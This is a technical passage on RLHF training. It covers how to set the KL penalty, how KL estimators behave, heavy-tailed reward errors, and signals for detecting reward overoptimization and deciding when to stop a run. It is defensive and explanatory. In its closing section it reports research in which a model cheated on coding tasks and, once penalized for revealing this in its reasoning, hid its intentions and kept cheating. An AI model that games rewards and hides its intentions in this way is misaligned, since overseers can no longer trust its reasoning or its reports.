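Dividing rewards by their overall standard deviation can also make the penalty stricter than it looks. The penalty is weighed against reward differences between responses to the same prompt, so differences in average score between prompts don't matter. If the overall standard deviation is 1 but the typical standard deviation within a prompt is only 0.4, the penalty is 2.5 times as strict as it looks. Dividing by the within-prompt standard deviation, which is the square root of the average reward variance from "Testing a reward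 model before the run", avoids this. GRPO implementations often divide by the standard deviation of each prompt's own group of responses instead. This puts every prompt on the same scale, including prompts whose scores differ mostly because of noise, so a β tuned for PPO does not carry over.

Once the scale is fixed, a simple model gives a rough estimate of the effect of β. If the reference policy's scores on a prompt follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, the optimal policy raises the average score by 1/β and has a KL divergence of 1/(2β²) from the reference policy.

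| β | KL divergence at the optimum | Gain in proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 5.6 nats | 3.3 |
| 0.2 | 12.5 nats | 5 |
| 0.1 | 50 nats | 10 |
| 0.05 | 200 nats | 20 |
| 0.03 | 556 nats | 33 |

The lower rows are unrealistic because no response is likely to score 20 standard deviations above average, and few runs last long enough for the policy to find one. But the table shows why training is so sensitive to β. Halving β quadruples the KL divergence that the policy eventually reaches.

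### Fixed coefficients, controllers and limits

The simplest procedure is to keep β fixed within each run and try several values across runs. On normalized rewards, 0.03, 0.1 and 0.3 cover a reasonable range. Ziegler and colleagues used 0.1 for summaries of news articles and 0.03 for summaries of Reddit posts. All runs should be the same length and save checkpoints at regular intervals, so that an independent judge can score the checkpoints and the team can plot gold reward against both KL divergence and training steps. One run per value may not be enough, because Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences.

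That variation led them to use a controller, which adjusts β to reach a chosen KL divergence. After each batch it computes

error = (KL − target) / target, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2

new β = β × (1 + 0.1 × error).

If the target is 10 nats and the policy is at 11, the error is 0.1 and β rises by 1%. At 15 nats, β rises by 2%, the most it can change in one update. Doubling β therefore takes at least 35 updates. Ziegler and colleagues set targets of 6 nats for descriptive writing and 10 nats for positive sentiment. Runs with the same target are easier to compare because they end at similar distances from the reference policy.

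Ready-made adaptive controllers include PyTorch's *AdaptiveKLController*, which takes a starting coefficient, a target and a "horizon" that sets how strongly it reacts. But developers have mostly stopped using them. Lambert writes in *Lecture 10* of the course on RLHF that developers have gone back to a small fixed β, or to no KL penalty at all for many reasoning models, and that the widely used library TRL has deleted its controller.

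The KL divergence is zero at the start of a run, so a controller keeps lowering β. After 100 updates well below the target, β is down to 13% of its starting value, and the policy may overshoot the target before β recovers. Holding β constant until the policy first gets near the target should prevent this. A controller also lowers β whenever the KL divergence is below the target, even if gold reward has stopped rising, so choosing a target means accepting that much KL divergence.

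A hard limit only caps the KL divergence. The team picks a maximum, ends the run when the policy reaches it, and keeps the last checkpoint below it. Early stopping on gold reward needs no KL limit, but it does need a trustworthy judge during the run, which "Watching the run and deciding when to stop" covers. These methods work well together. A fixed β slows the drift, a hard limit ends the run if the policy drifts too far despite the penalty, and the team uses gold reward to choose which checkpoint to keep.

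### Estimating KL divergence from samples

Nobody can compute the KL divergence exactly, because that would require summing over every possible response. Training code estimates it from the tokens that the policy actually samples. Let ρ be the reference policy's probability for a sampled token divided by the policy's probability for it. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, discusses the estimators that developers now call k1, k2 and k3:

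k1 = −ln ρ, k2 = ½ (ln ρ)², k3 = ρ − 1 − ln ρ.

Suppose only two tokens are possible. The policy gives each a probability of 0.5, while the reference policy gives A 0.25 and B 0.75.

| Sampled token | k1 | k2 | k3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| B | −0.41 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Average | 0.144 | 0.161 | 0.144 |

The true KL divergence is 0.144 nats, so k1 and k3 are right on average and k2 is slightly off. But k1 varies much more from token to token. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* notes that k1 can even be negative, which KL divergence never is, and proposes a less noisy alternative. k3 is usually a good choice for charting the run.

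All the KL divergences quoted here are for whole responses, so teams should also check whether their code sums the KL divergence over tokens or averages it. An average of 0.02 nats per token is 10 nats for a 500-token response.

An estimator that measures the KL divergence well can still give the wrong gradient for training. The code can subtract the estimate from the reward, as in the original PPO recipe, or add it to the loss and differentiate it, as GRPO does. Changing the policy changes both the estimate for each response and how often the policy samples that response, but differentiating the loss captures only the change in the estimate. With k1, the resulting gradient averages exactly zero, so the penalty adds noise without restraining the policy. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) identifies this mistake in several open-source projects.

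In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on math problems with checkable answers, setting the KL penalty coefficient β to 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1.

| Estimator and place | Gradient correct on average? | Training |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | Yes | Stable |
| k1 in the loss | No | Unstable for some β |
| k3 in the reward | No | Accuracy collapsed, fully or partly, at every β |
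| k3 in the loss | No | Stable |

The collapse with k3 in the reward was not overoptimization, because the rest of the reward was simply whether the answer was correct. It can be explained by how k3 treats a token that is likely under the reference policy but has become very unlikely under the trained policy. If the reference probability is 0.5 and the policy's is 0.001, their ratio ρ is 500. When the policy samples that token, k1 is −6.2, which gives a bonus for moving back towards the reference policy. But k3 is 493, which heavily penalizes the same step and drives the policy further away.

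Of the two stable options, k1 in the reward gave better models. At β = 0.05, its relative accuracy gains over k3 in the loss were 6% on math tests and 19% on college science questions for Qwen, and 16% and 4% for Llama. Shah and colleagues did not test learned reward models, but the gradient errors don't depend on where the reward comes from, so k1 in the reward is a sensible default there too.

Putting k2 in the loss is another option. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) shows that its gradient is correct on average when the responses are sampled from the current policy, and describes a version in the verl library that reports k3 but trains with the gradient of k2. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) found sudden gradient spikes with k3 and steady training with k2 in experiments on diffusion language models, which fill in many tokens at once.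 However, if the code applies k2 to each token separately, the loss doesn't penalize an early token for leading to later text that is unlikely under the reference policy.

The same β can thus act as a real penalty, a different penalty or just noise. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons, recommends recording in the run's configuration which KL estimator the code uses, where it applies the estimator and how it averages the loss, because three popular libraries have different defaults and give different results from the same recipe.

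### Does the penalty prevent overoptimization or delay it?

Gao and colleagues tested this with a policy and a reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each, varying only the KL penalty. Runs that reached the same KL divergence had the same gold reward, whether the penalty was strong, weak, or absent. Stronger penalties made the policy settle at a smaller KL divergence, so Gao and colleagues compared the effect to early stopping.

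At a given KL divergence, penalized runs had higher proxy scores than unpenalized runs but no more gold reward. This suggests that the penalty let the policy raise its proxy score with less divergence, and that the extra score was entirely reward model error.

If the result holds in general, the KL penalty can either prevent or delay the decline in gold reward, depending on β. A high enough β prevents it by making the policy settle before the peak. With a lower β, the policy still passes the peak, but slowly, which gives the team more time to notice. The penalty doesn't raise the peak in either case, and only a better reward model could.

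The result may not hold in general. Gao and colleagues warned that it could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, and they used mostly default settings for PPO. PPO also slows the drift from the starting policy even with β at zero, because each update keeps the new policy close to a very recent version of itself. Gao and colleagues could not explain why this seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty. A team can check its own case with the sweep described above. If the curves of gold reward against KL divergence overlap, choosing β has mostly the same effect as choosing when to stop training.

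The experiment also provides little evidence about other kinds of collapse, for which there is better evidence that the penalty helps. In the theory of Korbak and colleagues, the penalty stops the policy from always writing the same response. Shah and colleagues found that it stabilized training in asynchronous runs, where the policy learns from an older version's responses. With Qwen3-4B, training on number puzzles was unstable without a penalty and stable with k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss, even at β = 0.005.

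### When reward errors have heavy tails

A small KL divergence may not limit the damage at all. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models proxy reward as true quality plus an error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding a value t eventually falls more slowly than any exponential in t. The paper proves that if the errors make proxy reward heavy-tailed while true quality is light-tailed, some policies have arbitrarily high proxy reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence, but almost no gain in true quality.

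A policy can raise its average reward with little KL divergence by occasionally producing responses that the reward model vastly overrates. Suppose a response from the reference policy has a 1/t³ chance of scoring above t, so one in a billion scores above 1,000. A policy that produces such responses 1% of the time, and otherwise matches the reference policy, gains about 15 points of average reward with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats. If it instead produces responses scoring above a million once in 100,000 attempts, it gains the same 15 points with 0.0003 nats, and nearly all its responses are as good or bad as before. If scores were normally distributed, producing responses that score above 1,000 1% of the time would require about 5,000 nats, because the reference policy would be far less likely to produce them.

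Kwa and colleagues prove that if errors are instead light-tailed and independent of quality, and true quality has no upper limit, then lowering β far enough makes the optimal policy's true quality arbitrarily high.

The argument therefore depends on how heavy-tailed real reward models are. Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 random token sequences with two open reward models, one built on Pythia 1.4B and Starling 7B-alpha, and scored 16,000 responses from Llama 7B-chat with Starling. The scores looked light-tailed, apart from an ambiguous result for Starling on random tokens. They then searched for sequences that Starling overrates. The best one they found scored 2.2, against an average of about 0.3 for normal responses, but it was so improbable that a policy writing it 1% of the time would incur 13 nats of KL divergence and raise its average score by only about 0.02 points. The search could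 not cover all possible sequences, but it found no sign of catastrophic errors that a policy could exploit with little KL divergence.

There are other reasons to doubt that this failure is common. The theorem shows that bad policies exist, not that PPO finds them, and Kwa and colleagues think reward and KL divergence will more likely grow together. Clipping rewards to a fixed range also prevents the failure, but causes problems when the real stakes are heavy-tailed, as in stock trading. A commenter on *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, an earlier LessWrong post about the work, objected that true quality may be heavy-tailed too and that almost any outcome is possible without independence.

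Kwa and colleagues accept that errors probably depend on response quality, and use this to explain why gold reward fell in Gao and colleagues' experiments. If real reward models had light-tailed errors that were independent of quality, gold reward should have kept rising. In their counterexample, errors are zero for very good and very bad responses and large for middling ones. The errors have light tails and average zero at every level of quality, but the highest scores all go to middling responses, so strong optimization returns the policy to average quality. A KL penalty can only limit how far the policy moves toward those responses.

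They also suspect, without proof, that with heavy-tailed errors a KL cap or a controller would leave true quality near its starting level, because the policy could make its rare overrated responses ever more extreme without increasing the KL divergence. For ordinary runs, this suggests checking the largest scores as well as the average, and clipping the normalized reward at a value that good responses rarely exceed.

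### A bound with three terms

The KL divergence is an average of log probability ratios over responses, so a few responses with extreme ratios can dominate the estimate. Some training code therefore clips each response's ratio to between −τ and τ when computing the penalty. For rewards between 0 and 1, Tang, Chen and He (2026) prove in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* that the objective measured with a learned reward and this clipped penalty differs from the true objective by at most the sum of three terms, with probability at least 1 − δ.

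1. **Sampling error:** (1 + 2βτ) · ( √(ln(4/δ) / 2n) + √(ln(4/δ) / 2nK) ), for n prompts and K responses to each.
2. **Reward shift error:** C · √L, where L is the reward model's mean squared error on the kind of data it was trained on. C measures how far the run has moved from that data.
3. **Clipping error:** β times the average amount that clipping removes from the log ratio.

With 1,000 prompts, 4 responses to each, δ = 0.05, β = 0.05 and τ = 10, the sampling error is at most 0.14. Extra responses to the same prompts shrink only the smaller of the two square-root terms, so new prompts help more if they cost the same. More samples don't reduce the clipping error, because clipping changes the objective itself. Choosing τ to balance the two errors means clipping the most extreme 14% of responses here, or 1.4% with 100,000 prompts. Tang and colleagues call this rule for τ a heuristic if the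 team picks τ from the same sample.

For a weak or mismatched reward model, reward shift is the most important term. C is at most the product of two factors, one for prompt shift and one for output shift. The KL coefficient β can limit the output-shift factor, but no value of β reduces the prompt-shift factor.

The output factor grows very fast as the policy moves away from the reference policy. If the comparisons came from the reference policy and the prompts match, C is at least e^(KL/2), which is 148 at 10 nats. Rewards run from 0 to 1, so a bound above 1 is useless. To keep the bound below 1 at 10 nats, the typical error on the training distribution would have to be below 0.7% of the reward range. The analysis, which includes no experiments, therefore explains what the errors depend on but gives no useful guarantee for an ordinary run.

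### Adjusting β for a weak or mismatched reward model

Few direct measurements are available to guide the choice of penalty. Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons only in runs without a penalty, and Malik and colleagues tried just one other value of β, a lower one, with mismatched reward models. The advice below is inferred from their results and the formulas.

If a reward model is merely noisy, the noise model from earlier sections gives a correction for β. When proxy and gold reward are both scaled to a standard deviation of 1, a response that scores 1 higher on the proxy scores sin(π · (accuracy − 0.5)) higher on gold, on average. Keeping a constant trade-off between true quality and KL divergence therefore requires dividing β by this value.

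| Accuracy on the policy's own responses | True lead per point of proxy lead | Multiply β by |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.81 | 1.2 |
| 75% | 0.71 | 1.4 |
| 70% | 0.59 | 1.7 |
| 65% | 0.45 | 2.2 |
| 60% | 0.31 | 3.2 |

If β = 0.1 worked with a reward model that was 75% accurate, a similar run with one that is 65% accurate should start with β at about 0.16. This is a minimum because the estimate leaves out the reward model's larger errors on unfamiliar responses.

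The correction is necessary because the scores are normalized. Noisy labels reduce the spread of a reward model's scores, which happens to make the KL penalty stronger relative to the reward when β is fixed. Normalizing rescales the scores, including their errors, to a standard deviation of 1 and removes this effect.

The right response to a mismatch depends on its source:

- **Output shift from the run itself.** This is what the penalty is for. A higher β or a lower KL limit keeps the policy near responses that the reward model has seen, provided that those came from the reference policy or a similar one.
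- **Comparisons written by other models.** The penalty holds the policy near the reference policy, not near the reward model's training data. If the two are far apart, the scores may be poor from the first step, and a higher β only limits how much the policy learns from them. Some comparisons between the policy's own responses are likely to help more.
- **Prompt shift.** A higher β again limits the harm and the benefit together. If only some prompts are unfamiliar, leaving them out of the run or labeling comparisons for them is better than restraining the policy on all prompts.

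If the policy barely moves from the reference policy and barely improves, the run may need a lower β, provided the reward model has passed its tests. Updating the reference policy between training stages also loosens the penalty, and the section "Retraining the reward model as the policy changes" covers when that is safe.

### Why best-of-N distances do not carry over

Limiting PPO to the KL divergence at which gold reward began to fall in a best-of-N rehearsal would stop it much too early. PPO needs far more KL divergence than best-of-N to reach the same gold reward, and in Gao and colleagues' comparison it also overoptimized at a much larger KL divergence. The KL divergence of best-of-N grows only roughly with ln N. PPO builds each change on the last, and without a penalty its KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

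Much of the KL divergence between a PPO policy and its reference policy has nothing to do with quality. If the policy comes to start every response with a word that the reference policy uses 1% of the time, this alone adds ln 100, or 4.6 nats, which is about the KL divergence of best-of-256 sampling. Conversely, as Gao and colleagues note, a well-targeted change can alter behavior substantially while adding little KL divergence, so a low value does not prove that the policy is safe.

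Proxy reward carries over to PPO better than KL divergence does. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward, the curves for the two methods looked much more alike, although PPO started with a larger gap between proxy and gold and then peaked at a higher gold reward. If the judge's scores turned down in the rehearsal once normalized proxy reward passed 2, a team should start judging PPO checkpoints closely as they approach 2, whatever their KL divergence, but should not automatically stop the run there.

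### Runs that drop the penalty

Several recent training recipes have no KL penalty. Lambert's examples are GLM-5, whose developers removed it to speed up improvement, and Moonshot AI's Kimi models from K2 to K3, which train without a reference policy. Lambert also co-wrote TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal. Its developers found that a small penalty made collapses less severe but lowered reward, and they chose β = 0. Shah and colleagues likewise got better math results with smaller values of β.

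These recipes mostly use rewards that a program can check, such as whether an answer is correct or code passes its tests. A program that compares a final answer with the right one works equally well however far the policy has moved from its starting point, while a learned reward model becomes less reliable as the policy moves further away. Lambert also calls checkable rewards much less prone to overoptimization than learned ones. A policy can still exploit them by learning to pass weak tests without solving the problem.

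Such recipes have also replaced the KL penalty with a different restraint. In long tasks with many tool calls, the main danger is that the policy being trained differs from the version that generated the responses, either because the software runs them separately or because the responses are a few updates old. TMax had no instabilities in tasks with fewer than 5 turns, but they became more common beyond 10. To limit the effect of this mismatch, GLM-5 and Kimi ignore tokens to which the two versions assign very different probabilities. This keeps each update sound, but it doesn't stop the policy from drifting over many updates towards responses that a learned reward model overrates.

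Gao and colleagues' main experiments had no KL penalty, so they show roughly what to expect when a team copies β = 0 to a run with a learned reward model. Gold reward eventually falls, but the team can avoid this by measuring it and stopping in time. If a run combines learned and rule-based rewards, such as a reward model for style and a test for correctness, the learned part still needs a penalty or a KL limit.

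## Watching the run and deciding when to stop

To stop a run in time, a team needs to know when gold reward has peaked, and the proxy reward used in training does not show this. Proxy reward keeps rising during overoptimization, so its curve can look the same before and after the peak. The training loss does not show the peak either, because the algorithm computes it from the same proxy. If proxy reward falls or stays flat, something is probably wrong with the settings or the numerics.

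Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023) trained a 7-billion-parameter policy with plain PPO in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*. The loss converged smoothly and reward rose, but human and GPT-4 judges did not find that higher rewards meant better responses. When the reward model's scores stopped matching the judges' assessments, KL divergence from the reference policy shifted markedly, responses became longer, and perplexity, a measure of how uncertain the policy is about each token, fell. Zheng and colleagues therefore recommended monitoring these three measurements instead of reward and loss.

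That recommendation is still standard, but the evidence for it is modest. Zheng and colleagues chose the measurements by comparing good and bad runs after the fact, so their comparison shows which changes accompany collapse but not how often the same changes occur in healthy runs. Length and perplexity changed in a similar way early in training with every PPO variant they tried, including the stable ones. They also found that such measurements can reveal serious deviations but are hard to use for ranking two policies of similar quality.

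In the plain PPO run, the distribution of proxy reward scores drifted away from its original shape and grew a long tail, a useful clue that the average hides. Plotting the 99th percentile next to the mean takes almost no extra work and will show such a tail.

### Signals from the responses themselves

The easiest signals to compute use only the sampled text and the probabilities that the training code already calculates. Let A be the average of −ln(probability) per token under the policy, and B the same average under the reference policy, both over the policy's own responses. Perplexity is e^A. If the policy samples at temperature 1, A also estimates its entropy per token, so perplexity and entropy are the same signal. B − A is the KL divergence per token. The invented figures below show how these signals can distinguish different problems in 300-token responses.

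| State of the policy | A | B | Perplexity | KL per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the run | 0.90 | 0.90 | 2.5 | 0 nats |
| Moderate training | 0.80 | 0.85 | 2.2 | 15 nats |
| Fluent template | 0.30 | 0.50 | 1.3 | 60 nats |
| Broken text, repeated confidently | 0.30 | 1.50 | 1.3 | 360 nats |

The last two policies are equally sure of themselves, but the reference policy finds one of them much stranger.

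The team should compute all of these on a fixed set of a few hundred prompts as well as on the training batches. Otherwise an unusual batch can look like a change in the policy. *The post-training instrument cluster* (von Csefalvay, 2025), a practitioner's guide, names unusual batches as a common cause of sudden spikes in KL divergence.

**KL divergence** may jump or start to rise faster before a run goes wrong. But Wang and colleagues point out in their survey that it ignores the direction of a change, so good and bad changes can have the same value. KL per response also grows with response length, even if KL per token stays the same, so it helps to plot both. No single value signals danger in every run. The best guide is an earlier run with the same reward model and settings, since Gao and colleagues saw gold reward peak at almost the same KL divergence for two sizes of policy.

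The useful figures for response length are the mean, the variance and the share of responses that hit the length limit. Von Csefalvay suggests investigating when the mean moves more than 30% from its value before reinforcement learning, the variance moves more than 50%, or more than 20% of responses hit the limit. These cutoffs are rules of thumb from experience, not measured thresholds. A shrinking variance may mean the policy is settling on one template, and a falling mean may mean it has learned to avoid penalties by giving short responses.

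Longer answers may be better answers. To check, a team can first compare proxy reward among responses of similar length. If the overall average has risen by 1.0 since the start, but the average among responses of 200 to 250 tokens has risen by only 0.2, most of the gain came with the extra length. The team can then have someone read a few of the long responses to judge whether they are better.

Successful training lowers both perplexity and entropy because the policy learns to prefer some responses to others. A steady decline is normal, unlike a sudden drop towards zero. Neither measure shows whether the policy has become confident about good answers or has found a pattern that merely earns high reward model scores.

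A simple measure of repetition within a response is the share of its four-word sequences that repeat earlier ones. This catches loops but misses a policy that gives nearly the same answer to every prompt. To detect this, the team counts how often four-word sequences recur across responses to unrelated prompts. The broken summaries that Stiennon and colleagues printed would have stood out on the second measure, since they used the same phrases for unrelated posts. Some repetition is legitimate, for example in code or in a format that the prompt requests.

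Two figures in the PPO logs can help detect numerical failure. PPO limits each update by clipping the ratio between a token's new and old probabilities, usually to between 0.8 and 1.2. According to von Csefalvay, updates are too aggressive if PPO clips more than 30% of tokens, or if the logged ratio regularly goes above 2 or below 0.5. A policy can still overoptimize while both figures are normal, because many small updates add up to a large change.

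Evidence that any of these signals comes early is thin. Von Csefalvay writes that length often changes hundreds of steps before more obvious failures, but gives no data. Zheng and colleagues describe a run with tightly clipped rewards that looked stable while its KL divergence and other metrics kept climbing. They only predicted that it would collapse with longer training.

### Energy loss in the final layer

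A signal from inside the policy costs little more. Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*, look at the policy's last layer, which takes in a vector of numbers for each token and puts out another. They define a vector's energy as the sum of the absolute values of its entries. The calculation has three steps:

1. For each token in a response, add up the absolute values going into the final layer.
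2. Subtract the sum of the absolute values coming out.
3. Average the result over all tokens in the response.

If (3, −1, 2) goes in and (2, −1, 1) comes out, the energies are 6 and 4, and the energy loss is 2.

Energy loss rose gradually during PPO in all three policies in the main experiment (Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B). Responses that GPT-4 labeled as showing common signs of reward hacking had larger increases in energy loss than other responses from the same trained policies.

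The proposed explanation is that the policy uses the prompt less. The paper proves that, under some conditions, a larger energy loss lowers the maximum amount of information the response can share with its context. The actual amount may not fall when the maximum does, so the theorem makes the signal plausible but doesn't establish what it measures in a given run.

Energy loss also rises in normal responses, so an increase alone is no reason to stop. Wang and colleagues describe the change as a precipitous drop in the size of the final-layer activations, but the original measurements show a gradual trend over training. An alarm set to trigger only on a sudden jump could miss it. Before relying on energy loss, a team can record it for responses from its own policy that a judge has already marked as good or bad, and check whether the two groups separate.

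### Disagreement among reward models

Reward models trained on the same comparisons with different random seeds should give similar scores to familiar responses, because the training data constrains those scores. On unfamiliar responses, the models extrapolate differently, so a wide spread in scores is a rough sign that the policy has moved beyond the training data. Anyone who drew a learning curve as described in "How many comparisons the reward model needs" already has three such models.

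The team first normalizes each reward model's scores on the starting policy's responses. Suppose three reward models then score one response at 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1, and another at 1.0, 2.5 and 4.0. The standard deviations are 0.1 and 1.5. The team charts the average standard deviation over a fixed set of prompts. A rise in this average before proxy reward levels off would suggest that much of the new reward depends on which reward model the team happened to use.

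There is little direct evidence that disagreement among reward models works as an alarm, because most work uses it to adjust the reward, a remedy covered in "Finding the cause of a failed run and repairing it". *InfoRM* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) includes one test of this remedy. On helpfulness prompts, GPT-4 preferred the policy trained with the paper's own reward model to one trained with an ordinary reward model by 54.5% to 12.0%. That policy's lead was smaller, 43.1% to 23.8%, over a policy trained with an ensemble whose reward took disagreement into account. The ensemble apparently helped, but the result does not show whether disagreement rose before quality fell.

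Disagreement among the reward models can also rise because the policy has started producing a new kind of good response. It stays low when all the models share an error, such as a bias learned from the same labelers.

*Evaluator Stress Tests*, which Wang and colleagues describe in their survey, look for a different weakness. During training, the method makes copies of the policy's responses, changing the formatting in some and damaging the meaning in others. If the formatting changes affect the score more than the damage to meaning does, a rising reward probably comes from presentation. This is the same kind of rewording check as in "Testing a reward model before the run", repeated at each checkpoint. It requires rewriting and rescoring responses, and it can only find weaknesses that the rewrites cover.

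### Outliers in a compressed representation

InfoRM, the reward model from the 2024 paper, also provides a more elaborate warning signal. It reduces the prompt and response to a short vector, typically 128 numbers long, and a small network computes the score from this vector alone. The training loss penalizes the information the vector carries about the text, so details that do not help predict preferences tend to drop out.

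Miao and colleagues mapped responses from before and after reinforcement learning into this space. They used GPT-4 to identify the trained policy's responses that were repetitive, needlessly cautious or off topic. Most of these lay far from the starting policy's responses. In an ordinary reward model's internal representation, outliers were not reliably bad responses.

The policy can train against any reward model. In the main demonstration, it trained against an ordinary one, and InfoRM only measured the responses. The team still has to train an InfoRM to make these measurements.

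The 2024 paper measures the outliers with the Cluster Separation Index:

1. Turn the current policy's responses to a fixed set of prompts into vectors, and group them with DBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense clusters without needing to know their number in advance.
2. Find the center of each cluster and its distance to the nearest response from the starting policy.
3. Multiply each distance by the number of responses in that cluster, and add up the results.

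If 500 responses form one cluster at a distance of 0.2, the index is 100. If 50 of them then move to a new cluster at a distance of 6, the index rises to 450 × 0.2 + 50 × 6 = 390. The index also grows with the number of responses, so that number has to stay fixed.

In the run against an ordinary reward model, the index jumped between steps 600 and 700, as outliers appeared, and stayed high. Tests with 16 datasets showed the same pattern, but the datasets supplied prompts for measuring the policy, so these tests are not 16 independent training runs.

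The paper's stopping rule divides the latest change in the index by the average of all earlier changes and ends the run if the ratio exceeds 10. This works for a sudden jump. But if each change is twice as large as the one before, the rule does not stop the run until the eleventh change, which is about 1,000 times the first. A fixed upper limit, set from the starting policy's values, would catch this drift sooner. Miao and colleagues acknowledge that the index has some delay and needs extra inference on test prompts.

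### From distances to an alarm

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, replaced the clusters with a statistical test. Their Mahalanobis Outlier Proportion gives each response its own verdict:

1. Turn responses from the starting policy and the current policy into InfoRM vectors.
2. Compute the mean and covariance of the starting policy's vectors, then measure how far each current response lies from that mean. The Mahalanobis distance counts in standard deviations and allows for correlations between dimensions.
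3. Compare the squared distance with a chi-squared distribution, which it would follow if the starting policy's vectors were normally distributed. This gives the probability p of a distance at least that large.
4. Report the share of responses with p below 0.01.

Mahalanobis distance accounts for how much each dimension normally varies, while straight-line distance does not. A difference of 0.5 is unremarkable along a dimension with a standard deviation of 1, but it is five standard deviations along one with a standard deviation of 0.1. Straight-line distance treats the two alike. In the experiments, Mahalanobis distance separated the responses that GPT-4 had marked, but straight-line and cosine distance did not. With 128 dimensions, the squared Mahalanobis distance averages 128 for normal responses, and the cutoff for p = 0.01 is about 168.

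The researchers tested four policies of 7 to 8 billion parameters. With an ordinary reward model, the proportion was low early in training and later rose sharply. In a further test on Llama 2 7B, they used it to decide when to stop. GPT-4 rated the resulting policy above both one trained to the end and one trained with a tuned KL penalty. The signal therefore came early enough to save much of the gain in that setting, which is stronger evidence than a curve that only rises at about the same time as quality falls.

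Turning the proportion into an alarm takes a little arithmetic. With a false-alarm rate of 1% per response, a batch of 512 should contain about 5 outliers. The standard deviation is

√(512 × 0.01 × 0.99) = 2.25,

so three standard deviations above the average is 11.9, and the alarm goes off at 12 outliers. A healthy batch reaches 12 about once in 160 batches. That sounds rare, but a run of 1,000 batches would produce about six false alarms. Requiring two batches in a row cuts this to about one in 26,000. If the true rate of outliers rises to 3%, each batch still has about an 84% chance of reaching 12, so the delay is short.

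This calculation depends on two assumptions that a team should check:

- **The rate really is 1%.** Before estimating the mean and covariance, Miao and colleagues filter out unusual responses from the starting policy to make the rest closer to normally distributed. That narrows the baseline, so ordinary responses may exceed the cutoff more than 1% of the time. The remedy is to count outliers in several thousand fresh responses from the starting policy. If 2% exceed the cutoff, the alarm for a batch of 512 should be at 20.
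- **Responses are independent.** If a batch contains 8 responses to each of 64 prompts, one odd prompt can produce 8 outliers at once. Counting one response per prompt avoids this, with a new threshold for the smaller number.

Both InfoRM signals share weaknesses. GPT-4's instructions covered repetition, excessive caution and irrelevance, so the experiments provide little evidence about whether the signals detect flattery or confident falsehoods. A policy that writes the same acceptable response to every prompt might stay close to the starting distribution and produce no outliers. New and better responses could also lie outside that distribution and be counted as outliers.

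### Scoring saved checkpoints

All of these signals are indirect. Only a comparison by people or an independent judge can show whether responses are getting better. The judge must not share the reward model's errors (see "Testing a reward model before the run"). Its cost depends mainly on how many checkpoints and prompts it scores.

A workable schedule for a run of 1,000 steps, which a team can adapt to its own costs, looks like this:

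1. Save a checkpoint every 50 steps.
2. Every 100 steps, have an automated judge compare the policy's responses with the starting policy's on the same 400 held-out prompts. Show each pair twice with the order reversed, as both InfoRM papers did, because judges often favor one position. Ten evaluations take 8,000 judgments.
3. If a cheaper signal sets off an alarm, score the checkpoints on either side of it immediately.
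4. Have people compare 200 pairs from the judge's favorite checkpoint, and 200 from the latest one. If people and the judge disagree about which is better, the judge's curve is not a safe basis for stopping.

Even spacing in steps suits a run without a KL penalty because KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. Equal intervals in steps are therefore roughly equal intervals in the square root of KL divergence, the variable in Gao and colleagues' formulas.

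One stopping rule gives the policy 1 point for a win over the starting policy, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. On each prompt, the team subtracts the current checkpoint's points from those of the best checkpoint so far. If these differences have a standard deviation of 0.6, the standard error of their average over 400 prompts is 0.6 / √400, or 3 percentage points. The team stops the run and returns to the best checkpoint when the current one trails it by more than two standard errors, here 6 percentage points, at two evaluations in a row. It can also stop after five evaluations without a new best, since the run has probably stopped improving even if nothing has gone wrong.

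This rule won't detect a small decline. Halving the margin to 3 points takes four times as many prompts. The team should also plot each important skill separately, as in the tests before the run.

The best score also tends to overstate the true win rate. With 400 prompts and a win rate of 60%, each score has a standard error of about 2.4 points. If ten checkpoints are equally good and their errors are independent, the highest of the ten scores will be nearly 4 points too high on average. Using the same prompts for every checkpoint removes part of this bias, because a hard set of prompts lowers all the scores together. The remaining bias also affects the stopping rule, because an inflated best score makes later checkpoints look worse by comparison.

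Scoring the chosen checkpoint again on fresh prompts, and reporting only that result, removes the selection bias. It also helps to compare the best and current checkpoints on fresh prompts before abandoning a run. A team can choose a checkpoint more reliably by averaging each score with those of neighboring checkpoints, or by taking the earliest checkpoint that scores within one standard error of the best, which usually has the smaller KL divergence. Selection bias may also affect published results that report only the best checkpoint. In the RewardBench 2 experiments, training with one mismatched reward model raised the score from 54.1 to 54.5 at best, a gain small enough that selection alone could explain it.

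### When a signal becomes a penalty

Wang and colleagues argue that subtracting a warning signal from the reward, so that the policy avoids the problem, makes the signal itself subject to Goodhart's law. The policy can lower the signal by writing better responses or by finding bad responses that the signal misses. They cite Baker and colleagues, who found that a model's written reasoning often revealed when it was cheating on coding tasks. When training also penalized reasoning that revealed cheating, the model learned to hide its intentions and kept cheating.

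The survey applies the objection to early stopping as well as to penalties, but early stopping puts much less optimization pressure on the signal. A stopping rule chooses among perhaps 20 checkpoints, and the policy wasn't trained to satisfy the rule. A penalty acts on every update and steers the policy towards whatever lowers the signal. Using a signal to choose settings over many runs falls somewhere in between.

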